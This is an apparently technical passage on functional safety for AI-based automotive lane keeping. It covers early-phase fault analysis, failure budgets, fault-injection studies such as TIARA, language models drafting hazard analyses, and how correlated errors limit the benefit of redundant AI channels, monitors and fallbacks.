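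Developers also need to repeat the masking measurements and recheck the normal range of values, since the old clipping limits may now cut off correct values. If the chip's timing margin relied on a particular workload, they need to recheck the margin too. Most of this takes hours or days on a computer, provided the team has kept the tools, the circuit model and the people who know how to use them. A car maker that bought the accelerator as a closed product may have to ask its supplier to do this work.

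Instead of modifying the model, a company can return to the previous weights, as Airbus returned to L103+, but this helps only if the older model handles the problem scene correctly. Otherwise the company can restrict when the function operates, for example by disabling lane keeping in low sun on wet roads. The restriction also needs verification, because the car has to recognise those conditions reliably and hand over to the driver in time, but the existing evidence for all other conditions remains largely valid.

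## When analysis should begin and how to analyse a component that does not yet exist

Before a component is finished, engineers can still change the chip's number format, the size of its accelerator, or whether a second sensor checks the lane position. The usual argument for analysing failures as early as the concept phase is:

1. Early choices determine much of how vulnerable the component will be.
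2. Those choices are expensive to reverse later.
3. Early estimates are accurate enough to show which option is better.

*ALPRI-FI* (2024) describes a tool for injecting faults into an AI chip before its detailed circuit description exists. It makes a similar argument, though each step of that argument can be challenged.

### How much early choices settle

Some concept decisions strongly affect safety before anyone has chosen a chip or trained a model. Removing the steering wheel, for example, can raise the rating of a lane departure from ASIL B to ASIL D. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) assesses the hazards of a driverless depot vehicle separately for speeds below 10 mph, where the vehicle can stop within 10 metres, and for 10 to 25 mph, where a collision may kill. It also distinguishes depots that restrict access from those where people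 can walk anywhere. Limiting speed and restricting access may therefore improve safety more than any feature of the chip.

The case is weaker for the chip itself because, as Jonckers and colleagues found, how often its faults matter also depends on the network. A car maker often chooses the network after the chip, and may replace that network several times while the car is in use. The chip's design determines how often and where faults occur, but much of their effect can't be known until the network is chosen.

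Some choices also cost more to reverse than others. The evidence on late fixes showed that new chip masks are clearly expensive, but it gave little support to the claim that software mistakes always cost far more to fix later. Early analysis is therefore most urgent for anything that will be built into silicon or the car's wiring.

### How accurate an early estimate must be

An early estimate is useful if it can improve a decision. For example, the invented chip company from the previous section can pay $4.6 million to protect its chip now or risk paying $24.6 million later. If it estimates a 30% chance that the unprotected chip will miss its target, waiting would cost $7.4 million on average, so without more information it should protect the chip now.

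If an early analysis is right 80% of the time, for good and bad designs alike, a prediction that the chip will pass lowers the chance of a miss to about 10%, and waiting becomes the cheaper choice. The company's average cost drops from $4.6 million to about $3.2 million, before paying for the analysis. If the analysis is right only 60% of the time, a favourable result lowers the chance of a miss only to 22%. This is still above the break-even point of 19%, so the company would protect the chip whatever the result and gain nothing from the analysis.

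Some early estimates are probably not accurate enough. When Ahmadilivani and colleagues compared two number formats, detailed simulation and emulation both showed that the posit version was clearly more vulnerable. The two simpler models, which engineers could build earlier, showed a difference of only about one percentage point, well within their margins of error. A designer with only the simpler models could not have chosen between the formats on reliability.

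### When the assumptions change

Another objection is that an early analysis rests on assumptions that will change, so engineers will have to repeat it anyway. By the time the lane keeper reaches the road, it may have a different camera, a new network and a higher top speed. In *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, a review of failure mode and effects analysis, Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) write that entries in the table become speculative when there is no failure history, as with new technology. They add that companies often treat the table as a compliance exercise and do not keep it up to date.

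A team that can repeat its analysis overnight loses little if its first assumptions were wrong. In *Analyzing Hardware Accelerators' Reliability*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Limas Sierra and colleagues (2026) used emulation on programmable chips to inject 24,000 faults into a stereo-vision accelerator in 12 hours. They calculate that a commercial simulator would have needed 4,000 hours, or more than five months. They describe emulation as about 600 times faster, but their times of 1.8 and 600 seconds per fault give a factor of 333. This campaign needed a gate-level circuit description, however, so it could not have been run in the concept phase. Tables that people fill in by hand also take longer to redo.

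Engineers should record what each analysis result depends on and which event makes it out of date. The methods below are roughly in the order engineers can use them.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Typical error | Update when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure analysis of functions | Functions and driving situations | Hazards and integrity levels | Missed hazards; wrong grades | A function, the speed range or the driver's role changes |
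| Provisional failure budgets | Limit for the whole function; list of components | Limit for each component | A share that no affordable design can meet | A component exceeds its share, or the integrity level changes |
| Documented assumptions | Expected use in a future system | Requirements for the component and conditions on its use | An assumption that is false in a particular car | A customer chooses the component or changes how it is used |
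| Data from earlier chips | Old fault rates, sizes and operating conditions | Expected fault rate | Often a factor of several | The manufacturing process changes, or tests of the new chip arrive |
| Analytical vulnerability estimates | Architecture, network and data on basic circuits | Share of faults that matter | A few percent if the inputs are right, several-fold if not | The network changes, or a detailed circuit description exists |
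| Virtual prototype | Trained model, controller, simulated car and road | Effect of each fault on the car's movement | Finds severe faults but gives poor absolute rates | The weights, controller or speed change, or hardware arrives |

### Functions before parts

Engineers can start an FMEA from the parts or from the functions. Younus and colleagues warn that starting from the parts can lead to costly redesigns, because engineers may find problems late. Under the car industry's current guideline, engineers start from the whole system and work down. In the guideline's example of an electric window, the motor turns too weakly because a switching part connects the wrong coils, and it does so because a plastic holder bends. Each failure causes the one at the level above, so engineers can begin with "motor too weak" and add the holder once somebody has designed it.

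The depot study used four of the usual guide words (loss, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent) and identified eight hazards. For the function "report the lane position", the same words give a missing position, an error in either direction, and an intermittent position. None of these depends on the chip or the network, so this part of the analysis remains valid when the engineers change the hardware.

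Function analysis misses problems that the implementation creates. The list of functions contains no power supply, for example, so a voltage dip that disables both the AI component and its plausibility check won't appear in the analysis until engineers have an architecture. The grades also depend on judgement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial car projects and had two safety engineers review each one. The reviewers agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Teams that write analyses from scratch probably disagree more, because these reviewers were checking existing ones.

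### Budgets and assumptions

A provisional budget divides the permitted failure rate among components before anyone knows what each can achieve. ASIL D allows 10 FIT for all the hardware, of which engineers might give 4 to the AI chip and 5 to everything else, keeping 1 in reserve. Even a rough budget lets them see which unknowns matter most.

Suppose the chip is likely to have 200 FIT of faults. With the residual-rate formula from the FMEDA, the required coverage c follows from

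200 × d × (1 − c) ≤ 4.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues' estimates of d, the share of faults that are dangerous, range from about 5% to 87% for one floating-point unit. If d is 5%, a safety mechanism needs to catch only 60% of dangerous faults, but if d is 87%, it must catch 97.7%. A few simple checks might catch 60%, whereas catching 97.7% probably requires checksums or duplicated circuits. The engineers should therefore get a better estimate of d before they fix the chip's size.

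Chip makers often have to analyse a planned chip without knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262 permits this and calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes a use, derives safety requirements from it, and develops the chip to meet them. It gives its customers a list of the assumptions. A car maker that buys the chip must check each assumption against the actual car. If one is false, the car maker can add protection elsewhere, or the supplier can change the chip and repeat the affected analysis.

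For a lane-keeping chip, the list might include an external timer that restarts the chip if it hangs, and a life of 8,000 operating hours. A family car may never run that long, but a robotaxi that drives 16 hours a day would do so in less than a year and a half, so its maker could not rely on the supplier's analysis of ageing.

Assumptions are harder to check when the component is a trained model. A supplier can state the lowest light level or the heaviest rain in which it tested the model, and a car maker can compare those limits with the intended use. But an assumption such as "road markings resemble those in the training data" can be false in ways that neither company has thought of. The car maker therefore needs to test the model on the roads where its cars will be driven, as well as read the supplier's list of assumptions.

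### Data from earlier chips

For a new chip based on an older one, engineers can scale the old fault rate:

λ_new ≈ λ_old × (size ratio) × (process ratio).

If the old chip's registers had 60 FIT of soft errors, the new chip has twice as many registers, and the new manufacturing process cuts the rate per register to a third, the estimate is 40 FIT. The process ratio is often the least reliable input. Glitches in the logic matter more in newer processes, so an average ratio can be too optimistic for blocks with a lot of logic.

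Data on ageing in an earlier chip apply less well to its successor than data on soft errors do. ByteDance found many of its defective GPUs late, so if an earlier chip shows no defects in six months of field use, that is weak evidence about later defects. Test results for an earlier trained model are also of limited use for its replacement. If the previous lane detector failed in low sun, engineers should test the new one in low sun, but they should not reuse the old error rate.

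### Estimates from the architecture

Once an architecture exists, engineers can estimate how many faults will matter without simulating every wire. One method uses a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between nodes according to fixed rules. Ahmadilivani and colleagues built one for the tensor core, in which nodes represent adders and multipliers, and tokens represent correct or corrupted data. They injected faults into the basic circuits to measure the effects, then simulated how an error in one circuit would spread. Four simulations took about 20 minutes in total, compared with several hours for complete fault injection.

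The estimates were within about 7% of the results of complete fault injection. However, the vulnerability of the posit version was about 27% when the fault's timing was set to 600 nanoseconds and 90% at 900 nanoseconds. An engineer who assumes the wrong timing can misjudge the vulnerability by a factor of three, even if the model's calculations are correct. The method also requires measurements of existing adders and multipliers, so it suits new arrangements of known circuits better than new circuits.

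Ahmadilivani and colleagues also describe a semi-analytical method for choosing the size of a systolic array. Their array has 256 by 256 multiplier units, and each layer of a network can use all of them or a smaller block of 128 by 128, 64 by 64 or 32 by 32. Weights move down the columns, inputs move along the rows, and each unit keeps its own running total, so an engineer can work out what a flipped bit will corrupt. A wrong weight affects the units below it, a wrong input affects the units to its right, and a wrong total affects one output. The method calculates the resulting error in the layer's output instead of simulating every clock cycle, then checks whether the network chooses a different class.

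They injected more than 1,000 faults into each convolutional layer of three image classifiers, and measured the running time and the share of units in use for each array size. They calculated efficiency as that share divided by the running time. They compared three ways of choosing a size for each layer, based on the lowest vulnerability, the highest efficiency, or a compromise between the two. The compromise uses a size that is best on both measures if there is one. Otherwise it uses a size whose vulnerability is below 60% of the worst or, if there is none, the most efficient size that is not the most vulnerable.

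The compromise design was 5.5% to 8.3% less vulnerable than the design chosen for efficiency alone, and 1.6 to 14.7 times as efficient as the one chosen for low vulnerability alone. The reduction in vulnerability was less than 0.2 percentage points, because on average at most about 2% of flips changed the class. With 1,000 injections per layer, the sampling error of an average over 16 layers is about as large. The experiment is therefore weak support for the claim that array size determines much of a chip's vulnerability, and better evidence that a fast design need not be much more vulnerable.

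The method also measures how often a flip matters but not how many flips occur. The full array has 64 times as many units as the smallest block, so it has more flips per second, although it may finish the layer sooner. To get a failure rate, engineers have to multiply the vulnerability by the number of active registers and the time those registers spend on the layer.

*ALPRI-FI* provides more circuit detail at a similar stage. The tool runs a network as ordinary software but replaces each multiplication with a gate-by-gate model of a multiplier, in which engineers can hold any of 438 points at 0 or 1. They also specify which unit performs which multiplication. With the first version of the multiplier model, testing ResNet-50 on a standard image set would have taken about 412 days instead of 220 minutes. The finished tool is still about 1,100 times slower than normal software, so the researchers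 used a computing cluster.

In one set of experiments, classification accuracy fell significantly when 250 to 2,000 units per million were faulty, which is 16 to 130 units in a 256 by 256 array. Eyeriss, a research chip, has only 168 units, so a single faulty unit is a larger share than that. Faults near a multiplier's most significant bits did the most damage, so a designer could protect those parts first.

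The comparison of whole chips was less clear because the results depended on where the researchers injected faults. All three architectures looked more resilient when they injected faults mainly into heavily used units than when they chose units at random. With that weighting, the large array did best at high fault rates. The right weighting depends on the cause of the fault. Manufacturing defects can occur as easily in idle units as in busy ones, but ageing is more likely to affect busy units. A designer could therefore rank the architectures differently for new chips and old ones. The tool covers only arithmetic units, which take up 27% to 40% of an accelerator's area, and omits the control logic, where single faults can do more damage.

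### TIARA: simulating the car before the chip exists

The estimates so far cover only the network's output. A virtual prototype also includes the camera, controller, car and road. *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses one to test TIARA, a method for finding which faults would change a car's path. TIARA needs a trained model but not a finished chip. The prototype's lane keeper runs YOLOP, a network that detects lane lines, drivable road and other vehicles. Software uses the lane lines to calculate how far the car is from the lane's centre, and a simple controller steers it back.

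TIARA has two steps, because simulating a drive takes much longer than processing a few pictures. In the static step, Hegde and colleagues flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's roughly 7.94 million weights, one at a time, and measured how far the calculated lane centre moved in three pictures. They did this for nine scenarios: a straight road, a bend, and a road where another car changes lane ahead, each in daylight, at night and in rain. The largest shift was 4 centimetres on the straight road, 50 centimetres in the bend and 1.3 metres when another car changed lane. Flips in layers 15 to 33 never moved the lane centre, partly because some of those layers serve the network's other tasks.

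The dynamic step simulated a 23-second drive with each of the 1,000 most critical flips for each scenario, or 9,000 drives in all. The controller corrected most of the errors. In one drive, the steering angle rose to 45 times its fault-free value, and 2.4 seconds later the car's offset from the lane centre peaked at about 15 times normal. Continued steering corrections limited the effect on the car's path. At night with another car changing lane, 70% of the selected flips produced steering angles more than 1.5 times the fault-free value. Few of the flips took the car out of its lane.

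| Weather | Simulated drives | Lane departures | Share of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 3,000 | 2 | 0.07% |
| Night | 3,000 | 3 | 0.10% |
| Rain | 3,000 | 9 | 0.30% |
| All | 9,000 | 14 | 0.16% |

Hegde and colleagues report that 0.2% to 0.9% of the faults caused critical failures. Their counts match these percentages only when divided by 1,000 drives, but each kind of weather had 3,000 drives.

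The 9,000 flips were the worst ones, so neither set of percentages estimates how often a random flip would cause a lane departure. If no other flip caused a departure, the rate would be 14 in about 71 million, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers also simulated 200 flips that had barely moved the lane centre and 200 in layers where flips had no effect, and the car's steering stayed close to normal. But by the 3/n rule, 200 drives without a departure are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. The overall rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of tens of thousands.

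The choice of bit adds to the uncertainty. If the weights were ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, the most significant bit was the sign bit. Flipping the top exponent bit instead can make a weight enormous, which might produce many more lane departures.

The lane-centering car also moved at only 12 km/h, so it covered about 77 metres in each drive and the controller had plenty of time to recover. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. Some of the simulated movements look doubtful. Sideways acceleration peaked at 13.9 m/s², but a car turning steadily at 12 km/h on a circle with a five-metre radius would reach only about 2.2 m/s². In a separate test at 60 km/h, the car drifted towards the edge of its lane and an emergency function tried to steer it back. Two of the high-impact flips and none of the low-impact ones made the car leave the lane.

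The reported 43.2-fold reduction in computing time compares TIARA with simulating a drive for every weight in every scenario, which would have taken up to 288,000 hours, compared with about 6,650 for TIARA's two steps. The calculation assumes 14.5 seconds per drive for the exhaustive simulation but 13.3 for TIARA. Using 13.3 for both lowers the reduction to about 40-fold. The 6,650 hours also correspond to a third of a second per flip in the static step, but the reported times range up to one second. At one second per flip, the reduction would be about 13-fold.

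Engineers would normally compare TIARA with random sampling, since nobody is likely to run the exhaustive campaign. On the three daylight scenarios, the simulated drives took 56.4 hours with random sampling and 33.2 hours with TIARA, and both methods found similar shares of severe effects. The 33.2 hours exclude TIARA's static step, which takes about 2,200 hours on one processor core for three scenarios. The static step is worth running if a team wants to know which layers to protect, but not if it only wants an average failure rate.

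As a final check, Hegde and colleagues ran the network on a real Nvidia board and the controller on a second computer, while still simulating the car and road. They tested five high-impact and five low-impact flips. As in the pure simulation, there were two lane departures with the high-impact flips and none with the low-impact ones. Average steering effort for the high-impact flips was about 19% greater on the real hardware. The test supports the simulation of the network and controller working together, but ten runs are too few to validate a failure rate. Because the faults were still injected in software, the test also doesn't show that faults in a real chip would look like flipped weights.

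Retraining the model may change which weights are sensitive, so developers need to repeat the static step each time they retrain. That step took about 73 hours per scenario on the researchers' computing cluster, which is practical for a release every few months but not for every training run.

### Drafting the analysis with a language model

If language models could reliably draft failure-mode tables, analysts could start the concept phase with fuller lists of failure modes and revise them with less effort when the design changed. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes the FMEDA as still largely manual and expensive, and proposes using language models to write the first draft. Because these models can produce false content, the draft would draw on a database that links each requirement to its implementation, its test evidence and the relevant clause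 of ISO 26262. This is a research proposal and does not establish how much time such drafts would save or how many failures they would miss.

Wu and colleagues tested nine language models on their industrial hazard analyses, all of which concern a car that accelerates unexpectedly. The models identified the people at risk well, usually scoring above 0.9 out of 1, but their accounts of how the malfunction would lead to an accident scored only about 0.2 at best. The models may have lost some of these points unfairly. In one example, the experts' text mentions a downhill road that does not appear in the printed scenario.

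The models had a clearer weakness in grading the risk. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for assigning the ASIL, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. The experts judged the situation easy to control and assigned ASIL B, while the model judged it nearly uncontrollable and assigned ASIL D. A few fixed rules graded controllability better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions.

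Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of ASIL A to C hazards that they wrongly graded QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. This is the most dangerous kind of error, because an engineer who accepted those grades would remove protection from hazards that need it.

*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could use a finished fault tree to diagnose a breakdown. The model questioned a simulated user who gave vague answers and later corrected an earlier statement. The best model found all the faults in 53.76% of cases. Most models failed mainly because they planned badly, for example by asking again about a fault the user had already described, and less often because they misread the tree's structure. The test is therefore poor evidence about safety analysis, which does not require a long conversation with a confused user.

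How Wang and colleagues made the benchmark is more relevant. Experts wrote fault trees for three scenarios, language models drafted the trees for the other 123, and experts reviewed the drafts. Models can therefore produce trees that experts accept after review, but without a count of the corrections, we cannot tell how good the drafts were or whether reviewing them was quicker than writing the trees from scratch.

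A high score for a draft can also mislead. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) warns that the share of elements a model gets right does not reflect the importance of the missing ones. A draft of the earlier lane-keeping tree that included four of the five basic events would score 80%, even if the missing event were the voltage dip, the one shared cause that can defeat both safeguards.

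Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores may understate what current ones can do. On this evidence, a language model can help analysts find hazards they have overlooked, but people should grade the risks and check the logic. Analysts should also list hazards themselves before reading the model's draft, because they can reject a wrong entry in minutes but may never notice a hazard that both they and the model missed.

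## Redundant AI components that fail together

If one lane detector is too unreliable, engineers can add a second, so that the car is in danger only when both are wrong at once. Engineers call each complete path from sensor to lane position a channel. A second channel helps only if it usually works when the first has failed, which its average error rate does not show.

### Independence, common causes and cascades

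Two failures are independent if learning that one has occurred does not change the probability of the other. For channels A and B, this means that P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails). An engineer can multiply the two failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent.

Suppose channels A and B each have their own camera and chip. A worn connector in A doesn't affect whether a particle flips a bit in B, so those failures are independent. Low sun that dazzles both cameras produces a common cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, lists several definitions of the term. The one in IEC 61508 requires concurrent failures of separate channels, while the nuclear industry's also covers failures a short time apart. The wider definition suits a car, because the sun may reach the second camera half a second after the first.

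In a cascading failure, one channel causes the other to fail. For example, channel A's software might crash and flood the car's data network with messages, so that channel B's correct position arrives too late. An analyst can distinguish this from a common-cause failure by asking whether B would have failed if A had been healthy. B would still have failed if the cause was low sun, but not if it was A flooding the network. Limiting how many messages each channel can send prevents this cascade but not failures caused by low sun.

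### The beta factor

The simplest model of common cause failure uses one number, β, the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. If each channel fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each of two channels fails with probability p = 10⁻³ and no failures are shared, both fail with probability 10⁻⁶. If a tenth of failures are shared, that probability rises to 10⁻⁴ + 8 × 10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻⁴. The pair is then only ten times less likely to fail than one channel, instead of a thousand times. A third channel would barely help, because in this model a shared cause disables every channel. That assumption is often too pessimistic, since a real cause may disable only two of the three.

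IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating β for hardware, but there is no comparable method for trained models. Engineers can instead measure the correlation ρ between two models' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that two channels with the same small failure probability p fail together with probability

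P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

When failures are rare, ρ therefore plays the same role as β.

Redundancy could also reduce testing. Directly showing that a joint failure probability is below 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million failure-free trials. If two channels were known to be independent, it would be enough to show that each fails with probability below 10⁻³, which takes about 3,000 trials per channel. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures would raise this to about 30,000 trials per channel. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) accept dividing a target among channels only if developers check that the channels are independent or include their dependence in the calculation.

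### What AI channels share

| Shared by both channels | Example of a joint failure | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Neither model has learned from snowy roads | Recordings from other places and seasons |
| Labels | Annotators marked old roadworks lines as valid | Different annotators and instructions |
| Pretrained parts | Both models began as the same image network and kept its weaknesses | Different starting networks |
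| Architecture | Both models shrink the picture and lose thin, distant lines | Different kinds of model |
| Software libraries | The same resizing mistake shifts both positions | Different libraries |
| Chip design | Both chips make the same arithmetic mistake | Different chip designs |
| Power | A voltage dip disturbs both channels | Separate supplies |
| Sensor | Dirt covers the only lens | A second sensor in another place |
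| Difficulty of the scene | Snow hides the markings | Information that does not depend on paint |

An engineer can find a shared power supply on a car's wiring diagram, but no diagram of the car shows that two models were trained on the same pictures. Buying the models from different suppliers does not rule this out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared one model from Google with one from the company Writer. When both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

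### One model on two chips

Running one model on two chips, like duplicating a circuit, protects only against random hardware faults, because both copies make the same mistakes on the same image. The common-cause factor β is therefore 1 for performance insufficiencies, and comparing the two outputs does not reveal these mistakes.

Giving the two copies slightly different inputs can help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which researchers reran faulty programs on slightly altered inputs. Depending on the fault, the second run failed between 0% and 99% of the time.

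*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured how often redundant object detectors fail together in a driving simulator. One detector with one camera got 19.4% of its detections wrong, counting both missed and false objects. With a second camera 30 centimetres to the side, 15.5% were wrong in both views, and with five cameras, 9.7% were wrong in all of them. Two different models using the same camera did about as well as five cameras, with both models wrong on 9.6%.

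### How often different models err together

Nagao and Machida compared all 21 pairs of seven detectors. For each pair, they report the share of detections that both models got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong. These two shares add up to the sum of the models' error rates, from which the other columns follow.

| Pair of detectors | Average error rate | Wrong in both | Wrong in both if independent, at most | Share of errors that are common to both |
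|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 18.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 52% |
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 36% |

The two YOLO models belong to one family and shared most of their errors. FCOS and SSD shared the least of any pair, but still nearly twice as much as independent detectors would. These results come from one simulated town, so the percentages may not carry over to real roads.

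The benefit of low overlap between failures also depends on the rule that combines the answers. When Nagao and Machida accepted objects that at least half of the models detected, four combined models scored 0.609 on mean average precision, slightly above the best single model at 0.588. Adding a fifth, weaker model lowered the score to 0.559. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 language models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

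Better models may share more of their errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten networks that classify pixels in images recorded at many wavelengths. The average overlap between two networks' errors was 0.471, but among the four strongest it was 0.537. All ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all of them from two classes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers. This is probably because better training removes the easy mistakes first and leaves the hard ones, which most models make. If so, β rises as the channels improve, and a value measured on early prototypes will be too low for the finished product.

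Gottschalk and colleagues tested which differences between networks make their errors less correlated. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights. When both networks were trained on the same data, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Separate training data lowered it to 0.58, while changing the architecture or the initial weighting method made almost no difference. For small colour photographs, separate data lowered the correlation from about 0.74 to 0.65.

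The two architectures in the letter experiment differed by a single layer, and such a small change probably makes little difference. FCOS and SSD are separate designs, which may explain why the kind of model mattered a great deal in the detector results. The separate data also came from the same collection, so a team that recorded its own roads and wrote its own labelling instructions might do better than 0.58.

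In the letter experiment, training networks strongly to make different mistakes lowered the correlation between their errors to below 0.3, but it also lowered their average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. Showing networks different views of three-dimensional digits worked better, giving a correlation of about 0.25 without special training. At that correlation, two channels that each fail on one in 1,000 pictures would still fail together on about one in 4,000.

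### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers had the same hope for N-version programming in ordinary software, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and a vote selects the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

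Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. One version failed on only 97 tests, but a version from the other university also failed on 94 of them, where independent failures would have produced less than one overlap on average.

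The students made the same mistakes without consulting each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small application and did not conclude that the method is useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that majority-vote groups of three versions were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in the method now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. If the same language model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students'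 programs did.

### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately developed programs can fail together even if the teams share nothing. Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a newly developed program will fail on it. For lane detectors, θ(x) is the share of all the models a company might have trained that would get scene x wrong. Two separately trained models both fail on that scene with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all scenes gives

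P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every scene is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard and each model gets a tenth of them wrong, while neither fails on the rest. Each model fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, and both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. A beta factor of 0.1 would give the same result, although the models share no data, code or hardware.

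The average can be better if the channels find different scenes hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two development methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If hard scenes also make up 1% of B's inputs, but only half of them are hard for A, the probability of a joint failure falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If none of them are hard for A, the covariance is negative and the two never fail together, which is better than independence. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warned that using a very different method for the second channel can make the pair worse if that method is much less reliable on average. The practical advice is to choose the second channel for its performance on scenes that are hard for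 the first.

### Different sensors and different methods

Different sensors should make errors in different scenes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that camera and radar errors can be completely uncorrelated, because bad weather affects cameras while irrelevant metal objects interfere with radar. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but according to the paper the errors are likely to differ, since the camera may miss an object while the lidar may report one that isn't there.

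Different types of sensors can still fail together. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and safety violations became significantly more frequent. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify sensor faults by origin and warn that software, calibration and combined faults are not independent across sensors. For example, an error in a shared calibration routine could bias the camera and lidar measurements in the same direction.

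*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a system which merges camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the road may need all three sensors to work. It proposes building separate channels instead, each able to support safe driving alone.

A second sensor provides full redundancy only if it can do the first one's job. Car radar can follow a crash barrier but can't detect painted lines, so it is only a partial substitute for a lane camera. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors.

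Another method finds the lane from satellite navigation and a stored map. Low sun, one of the camera's worst conditions, does not affect it. It fails where roadworks have moved the lanes, and leftover markings there can also mislead a camera, so roadworks would probably account for many of this pair's joint failures.

### Monitors and fallback functions

A second channel can be simpler than a complete lane detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify runs alongside a simple one that they can. The simple controller takes over when the system approaches an unsafe region. In a lane keeper, the simple controller might briefly hold the last trusted course, slow the car and warn the driver.

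This arrangement works only if something detects the problem. Littlewood and colleagues ask how likely any defensive software is to fail at the same time as the component it protects. A conventional monitor might reject implausible lane widths and sudden jumps. It shares no training data with the model, and engineers can check every rule. But it misses errors that look like a real lane. If the model follows a tar seam that runs parallel to the road at a normal lane's width, the output passes every check.

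A developer who tests a monitor on artificial errors can overlook its tendency to fail together with the model it checks. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of lane positions that testers have shifted at random, but only 70% of the model's own mistakes. It then misses 30 times as many of those mistakes as the developer would expect from the test.

Learned monitors have a similar problem. According to *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), related monitors of object detectors rely only on the detector's internal signals, so they can miss failures in which those signals look normal. The paper instead compares the detector with a general-purpose vision model. This is a sensible remedy if the vision model does not share the detector's weaknesses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal values. Errors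 of probes on different models were at least as correlated as errors in the models' outputs. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the better probe's mistakes.

Combining different kinds of monitors can catch more failures, but their false alarms add up. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that closes a box. One monitor, which checks whether successive plans are consistent, caught 99% of erratic failures. Adding a vision-language model to check progress on the task raised detection across all failures to 100%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 13%. That rate may be tolerable for a robot that can stop and try again, but drivers would learn to ignore warnings from a lane-keeping system that often hands back control without reason.

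The fallback determines whether a false alarm is harmless. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the lights red. A car at 100 km/h has no equivalent fallback, because it needs lane information even to stop safely. If the fallback uses the same camera as the failed channel, low sun can disable both. An attentive driver is a much more independent backup, but a car without a steering wheel needs another source of lane information.

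### Measuring the overlap before integration

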